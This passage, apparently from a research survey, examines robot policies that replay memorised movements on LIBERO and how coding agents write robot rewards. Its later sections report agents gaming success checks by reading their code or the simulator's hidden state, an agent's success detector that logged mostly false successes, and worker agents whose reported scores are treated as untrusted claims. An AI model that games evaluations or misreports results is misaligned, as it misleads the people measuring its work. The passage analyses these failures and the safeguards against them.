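The scores only partly support the ranking. The diffusion policy's lowest score is for the empty square, where replay and interpolation should differ most, and GR00T scores higher there even though it supposedly interpolates more. A score of 0.690 is also close to what interpolation could produce. If a cup moves evenly from one trained position to the next and the policy interpolates perfectly, the score falls from 1 to 0.5 and rises again, averaging 0.75. Across a wide gap the average could be lower, because the second-nearest recording may be on the same side as the nearest.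 ACT's score of 0.465 at the trained positions is odd, since a policy that interpolated accurately would match the demonstrations there. Its low scores may be due to inaccurate movements as much as to interpolation.

The plotted paths are therefore better evidence of replay than the averages, but they come mostly from one short task with a single demonstration per position. He and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and that larger ones might lead to real generalisation. GR00T's results suggest that earlier training on other data can also help, although other vision-language-action models still replay stored movements when an object has moved.

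## Memorised trajectories and the LIBERO benchmark

Vision-language-action models usually learn from far more data than He and colleagues' diffusion policy did, but many of them also replay memorised movements after an object has moved. Their scores on LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for such models, did not reveal this, because its test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes.

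### Tests that repeat the training scenes

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The researchers built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot applies knowledge from earlier tasks to new ones, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* still describes it as a test of that ability. The benchmark has 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. Evaluations of vision-language-action models normally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. Tasks within the first three suites differ in where a bowl is placed (Spatial), which item the robot has to pick up (Object) or what it has to achieve (Goal). The fourth suite (Long) contains tasks with more steps. The robot attempts each task from 50 starting states, and its score is the share of the 2,000 attempts that succeed.

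In practice, researchers train a model on demonstrations of these 40 tasks and then test it on the same 40, so nothing has to carry over to a new task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write out how little changes. The instruction, the objects, the surroundings and the goal all stay the same. Only the distribution of starting states differs, and the gap between the training version $p_0$ and the test version $p_0'$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$:

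$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_0,p_0')\le\epsilon.$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of starting states, so it limits how far the success rate can fall between training and test. If a policy succeeds from 98% of the training starts and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, it must succeed from at least 97% of the test starts, whether it looks at the scene or replays a recording.

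In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues measured how much the object positions vary. In the Object suite, each task file specifies a square 5 cm wide in which the target may start. In six of the ten tasks, the target is at the same point in all 50 starting states, and in the other four its positions span less than 2 cm. The researchers then wrote a controller that receives no camera images and no instruction. It looks up the target's average position for that task and runs a fixed pick-and-place routine there. On the task of putting the soup in the basket, this controller succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts. When the researchers drew the soup's position from the whole square, the controller succeeded in only 10 of 30. The same routine succeeded in all 30 attempts when it received the true position, so the new positions were not too hard for it.

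The experiment covered one task and does not show that any trained policy uses such a lookup. In the other three suites, the starting states do fill their squares, which are 2 to 5 cm wide. A fixed aim would work less well there, though the objects' starting positions still vary little.

### Swapped objects and changed goals

LIBERO-PRO starts from LIBERO's tasks and changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, the objects' positions or the task itself. In the position test, objects swap positions. In the task test, the robot gets a new instruction and a new goal in a familiar scene, such as picking up the bowl instead of the bottle. All the objects and actions occur somewhere in the training data.

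Zhou and colleagues tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion parameters. All three models score above 90% on LIBERO. The table gives their average success rates across the four suites, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Appearance and wording | Surroundings | Position | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
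| π0 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| π0.5 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

They also compared the gripper's path before and after moving the target, removing it, replacing it with an unrelated object, or replacing the instruction with nonsense. The path stayed nearly the same each time, so the arm kept reaching for objects that were no longer there.

The total in the last column conceals this, as Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out. It is an average of 20 scores, five tests on each of four suites. OpenVLA's total is

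$$\frac{8\times 0.95 + 4\times 0.68 + 8\times 0}{20} = 0.52.$$

Repainting a bowl or rewording an instruction does not change where the robot has to move or what it has to do there, so a policy that replays its training movement can pass both tests. Perfect scores on those two alone would give a total of 0.40. If the new surroundings did not disturb the movement either, the total would be 0.60, higher than any of these three models achieved.

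A policy that passes LIBERO by replaying its training movement is gaming the specification. The demonstrations and the test are both at fault, because the demonstrations show each object in only one spot and the test keeps it there. The merged datasets that Xing and colleagues studied had a similar flaw, with each task tied to a camera view.

### Moved cameras and blank instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change, including some that LIBERO-PRO leaves out, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

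| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

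The layout test includes two changes, adding objects to the table and moving the target. The extra objects did little harm to half of the ten models, but moving the target lowered success much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target stands instead of what it looks like. For OpenVLA-OFT, combined changes consistently lowered success more than the separate results would predict if the changes acted independently. For example, two independent changes that each halve the success rate should together reduce it to a quarter of its original value.

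The models depended on their cameras. When the experimenters replaced every image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. The policies were therefore not running open-loop, although a policy that needs an image to choose among stored movements would also fail with black frames.

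Rewording an instruction did less harm than most other changes, which could mean either that the models understand language well or that they make little use of it. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite but fell sharply on the Long suite. They then kept the scene the same but changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success fell nearly to zero, and in the attempts they examined, the arm tended to carry out the original task. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* also reports that models ignore changes in an instruction's meaning but fail after trivial changes to the scene.

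Two models with almost equal LIBERO scores can differ widely once conditions change. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) reports that VLA-Adapter scores 97.3% on LIBERO and 59.1% on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 scores 96.9% on LIBERO, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that it scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus. Most LIBERO-Plus tests change what the robot sees but not the task or the object positions, which may be why π0.5 does so much better there than on LIBERO-PRO.

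More varied training data helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues used their test generator to produce over 20,000 successful trajectories and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on tests with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on tests with a changed starting pose. The training data contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds.

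### The wrong instruction

LIBERO-PRO's most striking result, the near-zero scores on changed tasks, probably came partly from a fault in the evaluation code. To create a new task, the benchmark rewrites the instruction and the goal stored in a task file, but the code that most researchers use takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. If the task changes from picking up the bottle to picking up the bowl, the robot is still told to pick up the bottle but is scored on whether it picks up the bowl, so it would score zero even if it followed its instruction perfectly.

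Singh and Kanjilal describe the fault and cite an independent re-evaluation of π0.5, posted in the benchmark's public code repository. π0.5 succeeded in 4% of attempts at the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. Its leaderboard figure is 1%. With the new instruction, the success rate was 53% on the Spatial suite and between 10% and 22% on the other three suites. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction the models behind each leaderboard entry had received. In the re-evaluation, π0.5's total with the old instruction was 0.54, close to the leaderboard's 0.53, which suggests that at least the π0.5 entry has the fault.

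A success rate of 26% is still far below the 97% that π0.5 achieves on the tasks it trained on. The wording test has the same fault, since the reworded instruction never reaches the model, but π0.5 scored 0.96 whether it received the original instruction or the reworded one. The position test doesn't change the instruction, so the fault cannot explain the failures there. The re-evaluation found a success rate of 27% for π0.5 on that test, similar to the 21% on the leaderboard.

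The experiment with nonsense instructions is harder to interpret because it may have used the same code. If so, the models never received the nonsense, and their unchanged paths would not show whether they use language. Fei and colleagues' test with a blank instruction is more reliable evidence, because they emptied the model's language input directly.

### How far π0.5 adjusts its reach

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high LIBERO scores to rote memorisation, but π0.5's position results do not quite fit that explanation. In the Goal suite's position test, π0.5 succeeded in 88 to 98% of attempts at three tasks and never at five others. OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt at the three tasks where π0.5 succeeded, so replaying the usual movement was probably not enough to pass them.

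LIBERO-PRO also contains a graded test, which the leaderboard leaves out. It moves only the object to be picked up, by 7 to 35 cm along one axis of the table. Singh and Kanjilal used it to test π0.5 and their own policy, RageVLA, with 200 attempts at each distance.

| Distance moved | π0.5, x axis | π0.5, y axis | RageVLA, x axis | RageVLA, y axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
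| 7 cm | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 14 cm | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 21 cm | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 28 cm | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 35 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Some of these attempts were impossible. At 35 cm along the x axis, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the y axis, a shift of 28 cm leaves one task with its basket beyond the table's edge. A shift of 35 cm does the same to four tasks, and a fifth does not load. Excluding these attempts, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time at 35 cm along the x axis, and 55% and 52% of the time at the two largest distances along the y axis. π0.5 still never succeeded at 35 cm.

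If π0.5 replayed its usual reach exactly, a shift of a few centimetres should make it fail. Allada and colleagues tested this on their own fixed routine by shifting the point it aimed at. On two tasks with ten attempts each, a 2 cm shift reduced its successes from 16 to 9, and a 4 cm shift reduced them to zero. π0.5 might tolerate larger shifts than this routine if it closes the gripper differently, but it succeeded in 91% of attempts at 7 cm and in about 60% at 14 cm, so its gripper must have gone somewhere other than the usual spot.

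The results suggest that π0.5 starts from a familiar movement and adjusts it towards the object it sees, which works only near the positions it trained on. Pure replay does not explain the results, and a general ability to reach for whatever the instruction names would not fade with distance while the object was still within reach. The averages may also combine tasks on which π0.5 always succeeds with tasks on which it always fails, as in the Goal suite.

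On the same suite, π0.5 succeeded in only 19.5% of attempts when objects swapped places. The swap puts another object exactly where the target used to be, so an arm that moves to the target's old position may pick up that object instead, which could not happen if the position were empty.

### Re-arranged demonstrations

RageVLA, a much smaller policy with 0.21 billion parameters, owes its slower decline to two changes that Singh and Kanjilal made together. They first re-arranged LIBERO's demonstrations so that an object's identity no longer reveals its position. Their program divides each demonstration into phases, such as approaching and grasping, and assigns each phase the object it concerns. It then moves that object and calculates where the gripper has to go:

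$$\tilde{T}_{e,t} = \tilde{T}_o\,T_o^{-1}\,T_{e,t}.$$

Each $T$ is a pose (a position and an orientation), written as a matrix so that multiplication combines poses. $T_{e,t}$ is the gripper's pose at time $t$ of the original demonstration, $T_o$ is the object's original pose, and tildes mark the corresponding poses in the new demonstration. The product $T_o^{-1}T_{e,t}$ is the gripper's pose relative to the object, which the new demonstration preserves.

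Suppose a can stands at (10, 20) on the table, in centimetres, and the gripper is at (10, 15), so its offset from the can is (0, −5). The program moves the can to (40, 30) and turns it a quarter turn anticlockwise. The offset turns with the can and becomes (5, 0), so the gripper must be at (45, 30).

The program joins the phases with connecting movements, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task's success check passes. In about 70% of attempts, it places objects and fixtures at random anywhere the robot can use them, and in the rest it makes smaller shifts. Tasks with instructions such as "the bowl next to the plate" get only small shifts, because a large one could make the instruction false. The program also moves tasks to other rooms and table surfaces, and a language model wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction. This produced 132,610 training trajectories, about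 1,000 per task.

### A list of object positions

The other change gives the policy the objects' positions directly, so it does not have to work them out from pixels. A small network, built on the pretrained image network DINOv3, finds the objects in the fixed camera's picture. To locate an object in three dimensions, it predicts the object's height and follows the line of sight from the camera until it reaches that height. It then gives the policy a list of each object's type, position and orientation. In layouts not seen in training, it found 99.5% of the objects, with a median position error below 3 mm.

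The policy also receives a short code for the wrist camera's view, a summary of the fixed camera's image, a summary of the instruction, and the state of the arm. From these it generates a sequence of 20 actions, much as a diffusion policy does, and carries out ten of them before taking new observations. Singh and Kanjilal argue that neither change would work well alone. If the objects never moved, the policy would not need the list, and without the list it would have to find the positions in the images.

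RageVLA succeeded in 59% of attempts in the position test and 52% in the task test, where the corrected baseline for π0.5 is 26%. In the task test, RageVLA did slightly worse than π0.5 on the Goal and Spatial suites, and its lead comes from the Long suite (42% against 18%) and especially the Object suite (96% against 10%). On the appearance test it averaged 72%, compared with 96% for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal had not varied colours or textures in training, so the policy became robust mainly to the changes that its data contained.

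A second version, with an action network about three times as large, raised the total only from 0.72 to 0.73. ASPIRE, in which a language model writes a program for each task, also does well when positions or tasks change.

### Giving the policy the wrong positions

A policy trained on 1,000 layouts per task might still replay stored movements, and success in new layouts does not by itself rule this out. If an object can be placed anywhere in a square 60 cm wide, the nearest of 1,000 random positions is on average about 1 cm away, though a stored movement would also have to match the object's orientation and the destination.

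Singh and Kanjilal therefore altered one input at a time and left the camera images unchanged. In the main test, they gave each object on the list the position and orientation of the next one, so the soup might appear to be where the milk was. The table shows success on the Object suite over 200 attempts per entry.

| Input to the policy | Original layouts | Swapped layouts |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs correct | 0.965 | 0.965 |
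| Positions shuffled | 0.215 | 0.03 |
| Object list removed | 0.965 | 0.69 |
| Wrist-camera code removed | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The fall from 0.965 to 0.215 in the original layouts is the most informative result. Every object stood in its usual place, so a policy that ignored the list and replayed its usual movement would have done just as well as before. Removing the list is less informative because the policy can then fall back on the images. Training had prepared it to do so by sometimes withholding each input at random.

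Singh and Kanjilal conclude that the policy computes its actions from the listed positions and does not recall stored movements. The first claim is well supported, but the shuffled test does not rule out recall, because a large table of stored movements indexed by object position would fail in the same way. Some failures may also result from the conflict between the shuffled list and the images, which never occurred in training. Recording whether the gripper went to the false positions would distinguish these failures from those caused by following the list.

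The results are also limited to a single training run in simulation. The experiments did not measure the effects of the re-arranged data and the object list separately. π0.5 had trained on the original demonstrations, so the comparison does not show how much it would gain from the new ones. The object finder learned from labels supplied by the simulator, recognises only LIBERO's objects and needs the camera's exact position. A real robot would need another source for the labels and the camera's position. LIBERO-PRO also does not test the effect of moving the camera, which greatly reduced performance in LIBERO-Plus.

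### Learning to move before learning to read

*APT* leaves the demonstrations as they are and changes the order of training. In an ordinary dataset, hundreds of images and actions share a single instruction, so a network that starts from random values learns to predict actions from the images long before it has a reason to use the words. The method is based on the factorisation

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\ \propto\ \pi^p(a\mid v)\,\mathcal{L}(\ell\mid v,a),$$

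where $v$ is the images, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The first factor describes which actions make sense in a scene whatever the instruction, and the second how well the instruction fits each of those actions. The part of the network that produces actions first trains without any instructions, which teaches it $\pi^p$. The researchers then add new layers that receive the instruction and train the whole model.

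On LIBERO-PRO, this method averaged 27% over the position and task tests, and the paper lists π0.5 at 11%. The 11% matches the leaderboard, where π0.5 scores about 1% on changed tasks. Replacing that 1% with the corrected 26% raises the average for π0.5 to about 23%, or to 26% if its position score also comes from the re-evaluation, so most of the lead disappears.

Other experiments in the paper support the method better. In a pick-and-place benchmark with random layouts, the two-stage version succeeded in 84% of attempts with unseen objects, compared with 56% for the same network trained in one stage. On a real arm, the method picked and placed unseen objects in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 for π0.5. When the containers and surroundings were new as well, it succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16.

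### Training without demonstrations

A policy that never sees a demonstration has no recorded path to copy. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general 27-billion-parameter reasoning model, on LIBERO by reinforcement learning alone. At each turn the model receives the camera images, reasons in writing and outputs the gripper's next pose, and a conventional controller moves the arm there. An attempt receives a reward of 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares eight attempts from the same starting state and makes the responses from the successful ones more likely. If all eight fail, they provide no training signal, so training began with the three suites on which the model already succeeded about 2% of the time.

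LIBERO success rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares the four systems in per cent, with the corrected task score for π0.5.

| System | LIBERO | Appearance | Wording | Position | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 21 | 26 |
| APT | – | – | – | 27 | 28 |
| RageVLA | 96 | 72 | 93 | 59 | 52 |
| Reasoning model | 74 | 60 | 73 | 58 | 57 |

The reasoning model has the lowest LIBERO score of the three systems that report one, but on changed positions and tasks it does about as well as RageVLA, which relied on over 130,000 re-arranged demonstrations. Tang and colleagues overstate their lead over π0.5 on changed tasks because they use the 0.75% score from the original LIBERO-PRO results.

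They suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. The reward depends on the outcome and does not favour any particular path, and the model could already read instructions and interpret pictures before it controlled a robot. But agents trained with reinforcement learning can also memorise a narrow set of starting states, as Zhang and colleagues' throwing agents did, and the model lost about 17 points when positions or tasks changed. It also differs from π0.5 in size, earlier training and the controller that carries out its movements, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

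Some of what the model learned carried over to a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. The version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7 of 30 trials and the untrained model in none. After further simulated training on two tasks with a different two-armed robot, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of the same tasks on the real robot. This flexibility makes the model slow, since it needs about 4.3 seconds of reasoning before each movement even on fast hardware. A setting that cut the reasoning to roughly a quarter lowered its LIBERO score from 74.4% to 21.9%.

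## Coding agents that write robot rewards and controllers

People wrote most of the faulty rewards in the earlier cases by hand, but some designers now have language models write rewards. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), traces this change. In 2022, language models chose a robot's next move from a fixed list of skills. They then began to write short Python programs that called the robot's perception and movement functions. In 2023, a system called Language to Rewards used a language model to set the numbers in a reward, and a controller optimised that reward while the robot moved. The newest systems use coding agents, which are language models that write a program, run it, read the results and revise it on their own.

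### Eureka's search for a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write whole reward functions as code. The search works in a loop:

1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 candidate rewards.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
4. A separate measure of success, $F$, scores the trained policies.
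5. The model receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each of its terms and $F$ changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this loop and repeated the whole search five times, which makes 400 candidates per task. If $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces from reward $R$, the search looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}(R)).$$

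The Eureka paper tests its system on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of human-like hands. It reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The breakdown also gives 83%, but it counts tasks where Eureka's rewards either matched or beat the experts', which were all nine from one collection and 15 of 20 from another. The human-written rewards had an advantage because engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for them. Eureka had a different advantage because it chose its rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison.

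The benchmarks supplied $F$, which for the 20 two-handed tasks recorded only whether the task had succeeded. A policy that hacks a candidate reward without achieving anything scores badly on $F$, so the search discards that candidate, but it cannot detect a fault that $F$ does not measure. A person therefore still has to specify the task, in $F$ instead of $R$.

An $F$ computed in simulation also doesn't measure how well a policy works on the real robot. Li and colleagues describe a follow-up, DrEureka, in which a reward that Eureka had found in simulation produced a policy that could not make a real four-legged robot walk. The researchers then told the model to write safe rewards and had it choose ranges for randomising the simulated physics. The best resulting policy walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human design.

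Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka cannot produce its own measure of success. In their system, LEARN-Opt, language models write both the reward and the measure of success from a plain description of the robot and its goal. They report rewards as good as Eureka's or better, although the average candidate failed and they needed several runs to find a good one. However, a model that misunderstands the goal can build the same error into both the reward and the measure, so the measure will not reveal it.

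### Rewards that make waiting pay

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examined why generated rewards go wrong, mainly in grid worlds, simple puzzles in which an agent might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two faults were common. In one, the model misinterpreted the simulator's interface, such as the meaning of a variable or an action. In the other, which the paper calls reward flooding, the agent accumulates small bonuses without ever finishing the task.

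Suppose an agent earns 0.05 for every step it holds the key and 1 for reaching the goal, in an undiscounted episode of at most 100 steps. If it picks up the key at step 10 and reaches the goal at step 30, it earns 20 × 0.05 + 1 = 2. If it instead holds the key until the episode ends, it earns 90 × 0.05 = 4.5. The Lego arm that held its brick had a similar incentive at each step, but its full reward for stacking was larger.

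The proposed fix starts with a short training run of 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, a program warns the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without making progress. If both the reward and the success rate are below 0.1, it warns that the reward may be too weak. The model revises its code up to three times before the full training run.

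On a task with a key and a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. On KeyCorridor, a harder task, success was 31.2% with a single generated reward and 86.7% with the revised rewards, with large differences between runs. In a small room with lava, success was lower with one generated reward (38%) than with no shaping (64%), though these results also varied widely.

Further tests weakened the case for the warnings. Much of the improvement remained when the prompt simply listed the common faults in advance. When revision and one-shot generation used the same detailed prompt, none of the six comparisons, covering three language models on two tasks, showed a statistically reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing several rewards and keeping the best was also competitive. On simulated running tasks, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, the first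 warning raised false alarms.

### Watching the trained robot

Eureka's summaries contain only numbers, so the model cannot distinguish two policies with similar scores, even if one carries a package and the other throws it. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, give the model video as well. Their system divides an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, standing behind it, touching it and pushing it to a target. It then writes rewards with one term per subtask and trains a policy on each reward. A vision-language model watches several attempts by every policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the policy with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward.

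Li and colleagues compared the Reward Design Agent with a version of Eureka that used the same language model, GPT-5, and the same computing budget. On 12 tabletop tasks, both methods beat the human-written rewards by a wide margin, but only the Reward Design Agent learned to plug in a charger. The methods differed more on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. Their success rates were comparable, but in the package task the Eureka policy threw the package to the target instead of pushing it. GPT-4.1 rated how well videos of the trained behaviour followed the instructions, and Li and colleagues report an average of 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.47 for Eureka.

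Those ratings favour a method that already selects policies by a related model's judgement, since GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 may overlook the same faults. Averaging the subtasks is also risky, because a policy that reaches and touches the package perfectly but never pushes it scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75, more than one that scores 0.7 on every subtask. However, the policy has little opportunity to exploit the judge, because it never trains on the judge's scores. The scores only help to choose among at most 40 rewards per run.

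Human ratings support the concern about scores that ignore how the robot moves. In BIRD, a 2026 comparison of reward-writing methods by Li and colleagues, 9 of 67 humanoid walking and crawling policies earned more than 75% of a reference reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Across the whole humanoid benchmark, the raters' judgments of task completion correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.26), compared with 0.78 on a benchmark of tabletop tasks.

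Some behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to specify with a reward. In RoboForge, described in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a reference motion for the robot to imitate, watches the result, then revises the motion, the reward or both. In a study, 57 raters gave its policies an average score of 3.97, compared with 2.10 for a method like Eureka's. A version that never revised the motion scored 3.60, so most of the gain came from having a motion to imitate.

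### Programs that run but teach the wrong thing

Coding agents can now write the simulated task, the training script and the success check as well as the reward. HARBOR, one of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, does most of this across several simulators. In tests on four real-robot tasks with ten trials each, policies trained in three of the simulators succeeded in four to nine trials per task. Policies trained in a fourth, where the agents had struggled to find stable physics settings, succeeded in zero to two. Another system, RoboCoach, also changes the network and the training data. Its policies succeeded in 68% of real-robot trials, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared with the same budget.

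A program can run without errors and still define the wrong task. For example, a system called RoboGen wrote a reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it. The ARPG study measured how often code runs but fails to produce a successful policy. Claude Code, a general coding agent, wrote training environments for five simulated tasks, ten times each. On each of three tasks, the code ran in nine of the ten attempts, but none of those attempts produced a successful policy. ARPG's own agents, which first write a formal description of the task, succeeded in nine, four and four attempts on the same three tasks.

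A successful policy is stronger evidence only if the success check is correct. An audit of seven simulation benchmarks found 22 bugs, and some of the success checks accepted failed attempts. Coding agents add another problem because they may be able to read the success check's code. One team disqualified two solutions because the agent had read the simulator's internal state or searched exhaustively through possibilities.

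An experiment on RoboDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, tested the effect of letting an agent read the code that checks for success. The researchers chose 16 tasks whose success checks disagreed with the written instructions. One agent built a library of advice from the checks' code and detailed scores, while another built its library knowing only whether each attempt had succeeded. A fixed model then controlled the robot with each library, and the researchers scored every attempt with both the original checks and checks they had rewritten to follow the instructions.

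| What the agent saw | Success by original checks | Success by rewritten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the check and detailed scores | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| Success or failure only | 27.8% | 47.2% |

Access to the check nearly doubled the official score but did not make the robot better at following instructions. On ten other tasks, the robot succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts with the library built without access, compared with 71 with the library built with access and 65 with an empty library.

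Hiding the official success check from an agent does not help if the agent then relies on a bad check of its own. In SEAR, a benchmark in which agents practise robot tasks, one agent built a success detector from 16 attempts. The detector later reported 699 successes, 91% of which were false. The detector also ended each attempt and stored its result as fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

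### Separating measurement from editing

An agent that is allowed to edit a training program can raise its score by improving the policy or by changing the evaluation. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes AgenticRobotics, a system that removes the second option. A controlling agent fixes the measure, the target and the evaluation command at the start. Worker agents analyse failures, edit code and run the training, but only the controller measures the result. If a worker reports a success rate, the system records it as a claim and does not act on it.

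The controller also has to avoid mistaking luck for progress. Suppose policy $i$ succeeds in $k_i$ of $n_i$ attempts, and let $\tilde p_i = (k_i+1)/(n_i+2)$. The margin of error for the difference between two policies is

$$w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_1(1-\tilde p_1)}{n_1+2} + \frac{\tilde p_2(1-\tilde p_2)}{n_2+2}}.$$

The controller accepts a new policy outright only if its success rate is higher by at least $1.5w$, and it retests smaller gains on matched attempts. If the old policy succeeds in 46 of 100 attempts and the new one in 60, $w$ is about 0.14 and the required gain is about 0.20. The observed gain is only 0.14, so the controller tests the new policy again. This stricter rule was added after an earlier run in which the system accepted a borderline gain without confirming it.

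In Yu's tests, the strictest version of the rule wrongly accepted an average of 0.001 policies per run, and a signed record of the measurements exposed all six kinds of tampering that Yu tried. But the rule did not choose better policies. On the one series of policies that Yu measured, taking the last one beat every method that selected by measurement, by 5.6 to 10 percentage points. Protecting the measurement keeps false gains out of the record but doesn't make noisy results more informative. None of these experiments used a physical robot.

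### Rehearsing a movement or acting live

How much an agent can practise also affects what its score means. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 1,156 simulated tasks with 47 robots, and runs many of the tasks under different conditions. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the simulator's exact state and restart as often as it likes. For most tasks it then submits a list of low-level robot movements, which a separate program replays from the same fixed start. In the Standard setting, the agent gets only the robot's sensor readings and acts live, usually without a restart. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks, but a third setting, Realtime, removes that pause.

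The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working in the Codex coding program, solved 77% of 391 hard tasks in the Privileged setting and 30% of the same tasks in the Standard setting. Other agents also solved more in the Privileged setting. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, solved 59% of the Privileged tests and 25% of a slightly larger set of Standard tests.

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra some of the Privileged setting's advantages separately to find out where the difference came from. The survey reports the results for the 391 tasks, 50 of which ran in real time.

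| What the agent could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only, no restarts by default | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts from saved states | 53% |
| Sensors, exact states and restarts | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Restarts helped the agent more than perfect knowledge of the scene did. In 66% of the successes with restarts, the final attempt began from a saved state. This let the agent retry a difficult stage without repeating the earlier ones, but a real robot cannot return to a saved state.

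A movement list that works from one exact start may fail if an object shifts slightly, much as a blind walking rhythm may fail after a push. Using such a list is not a violation in the Privileged setting, because Wang and colleagues intended that setting as an approximate upper limit and a source of training data. It would become specification gaming if a designer took the 77% as evidence that the agent could control a robot from its sensors. Wang and colleagues guarded against simpler shortcuts. They judged every attempt outside the agent's control and removed the expert policies and demonstrations that came with the original tasks.

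The conditions also changed how agents worked. In a sample of 1,489 attempts, agents wrote a program in 82% of Privileged attempts and 97% of Realtime ones, but controlled the robot directly, step by step, in 61% of Standard ones. In a football task that supplied a graphics processor and training software, some agents trained a policy, and only trained policies won. Wang and colleagues chose hard tasks partly by removing those that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, could solve. This may have made the test harder for GPT-6 Astra than for its competitors.

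### One program for each task

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to write the controller itself. The program finds objects in the camera images, plans a grasp and moves the arm. After each practice attempt, the agent can inspect the inputs, outputs and images recorded around every function call. When a robot repeatedly failed to approach a radio on a table, for example, the agent used this record to find that perception had worked but the navigation target was too close to the table's edge. It then rewrote the program to try several directions. The agent stores such repairs in a library for later tasks. If repairing one program stops helping, it can write several different ones and keep the best.

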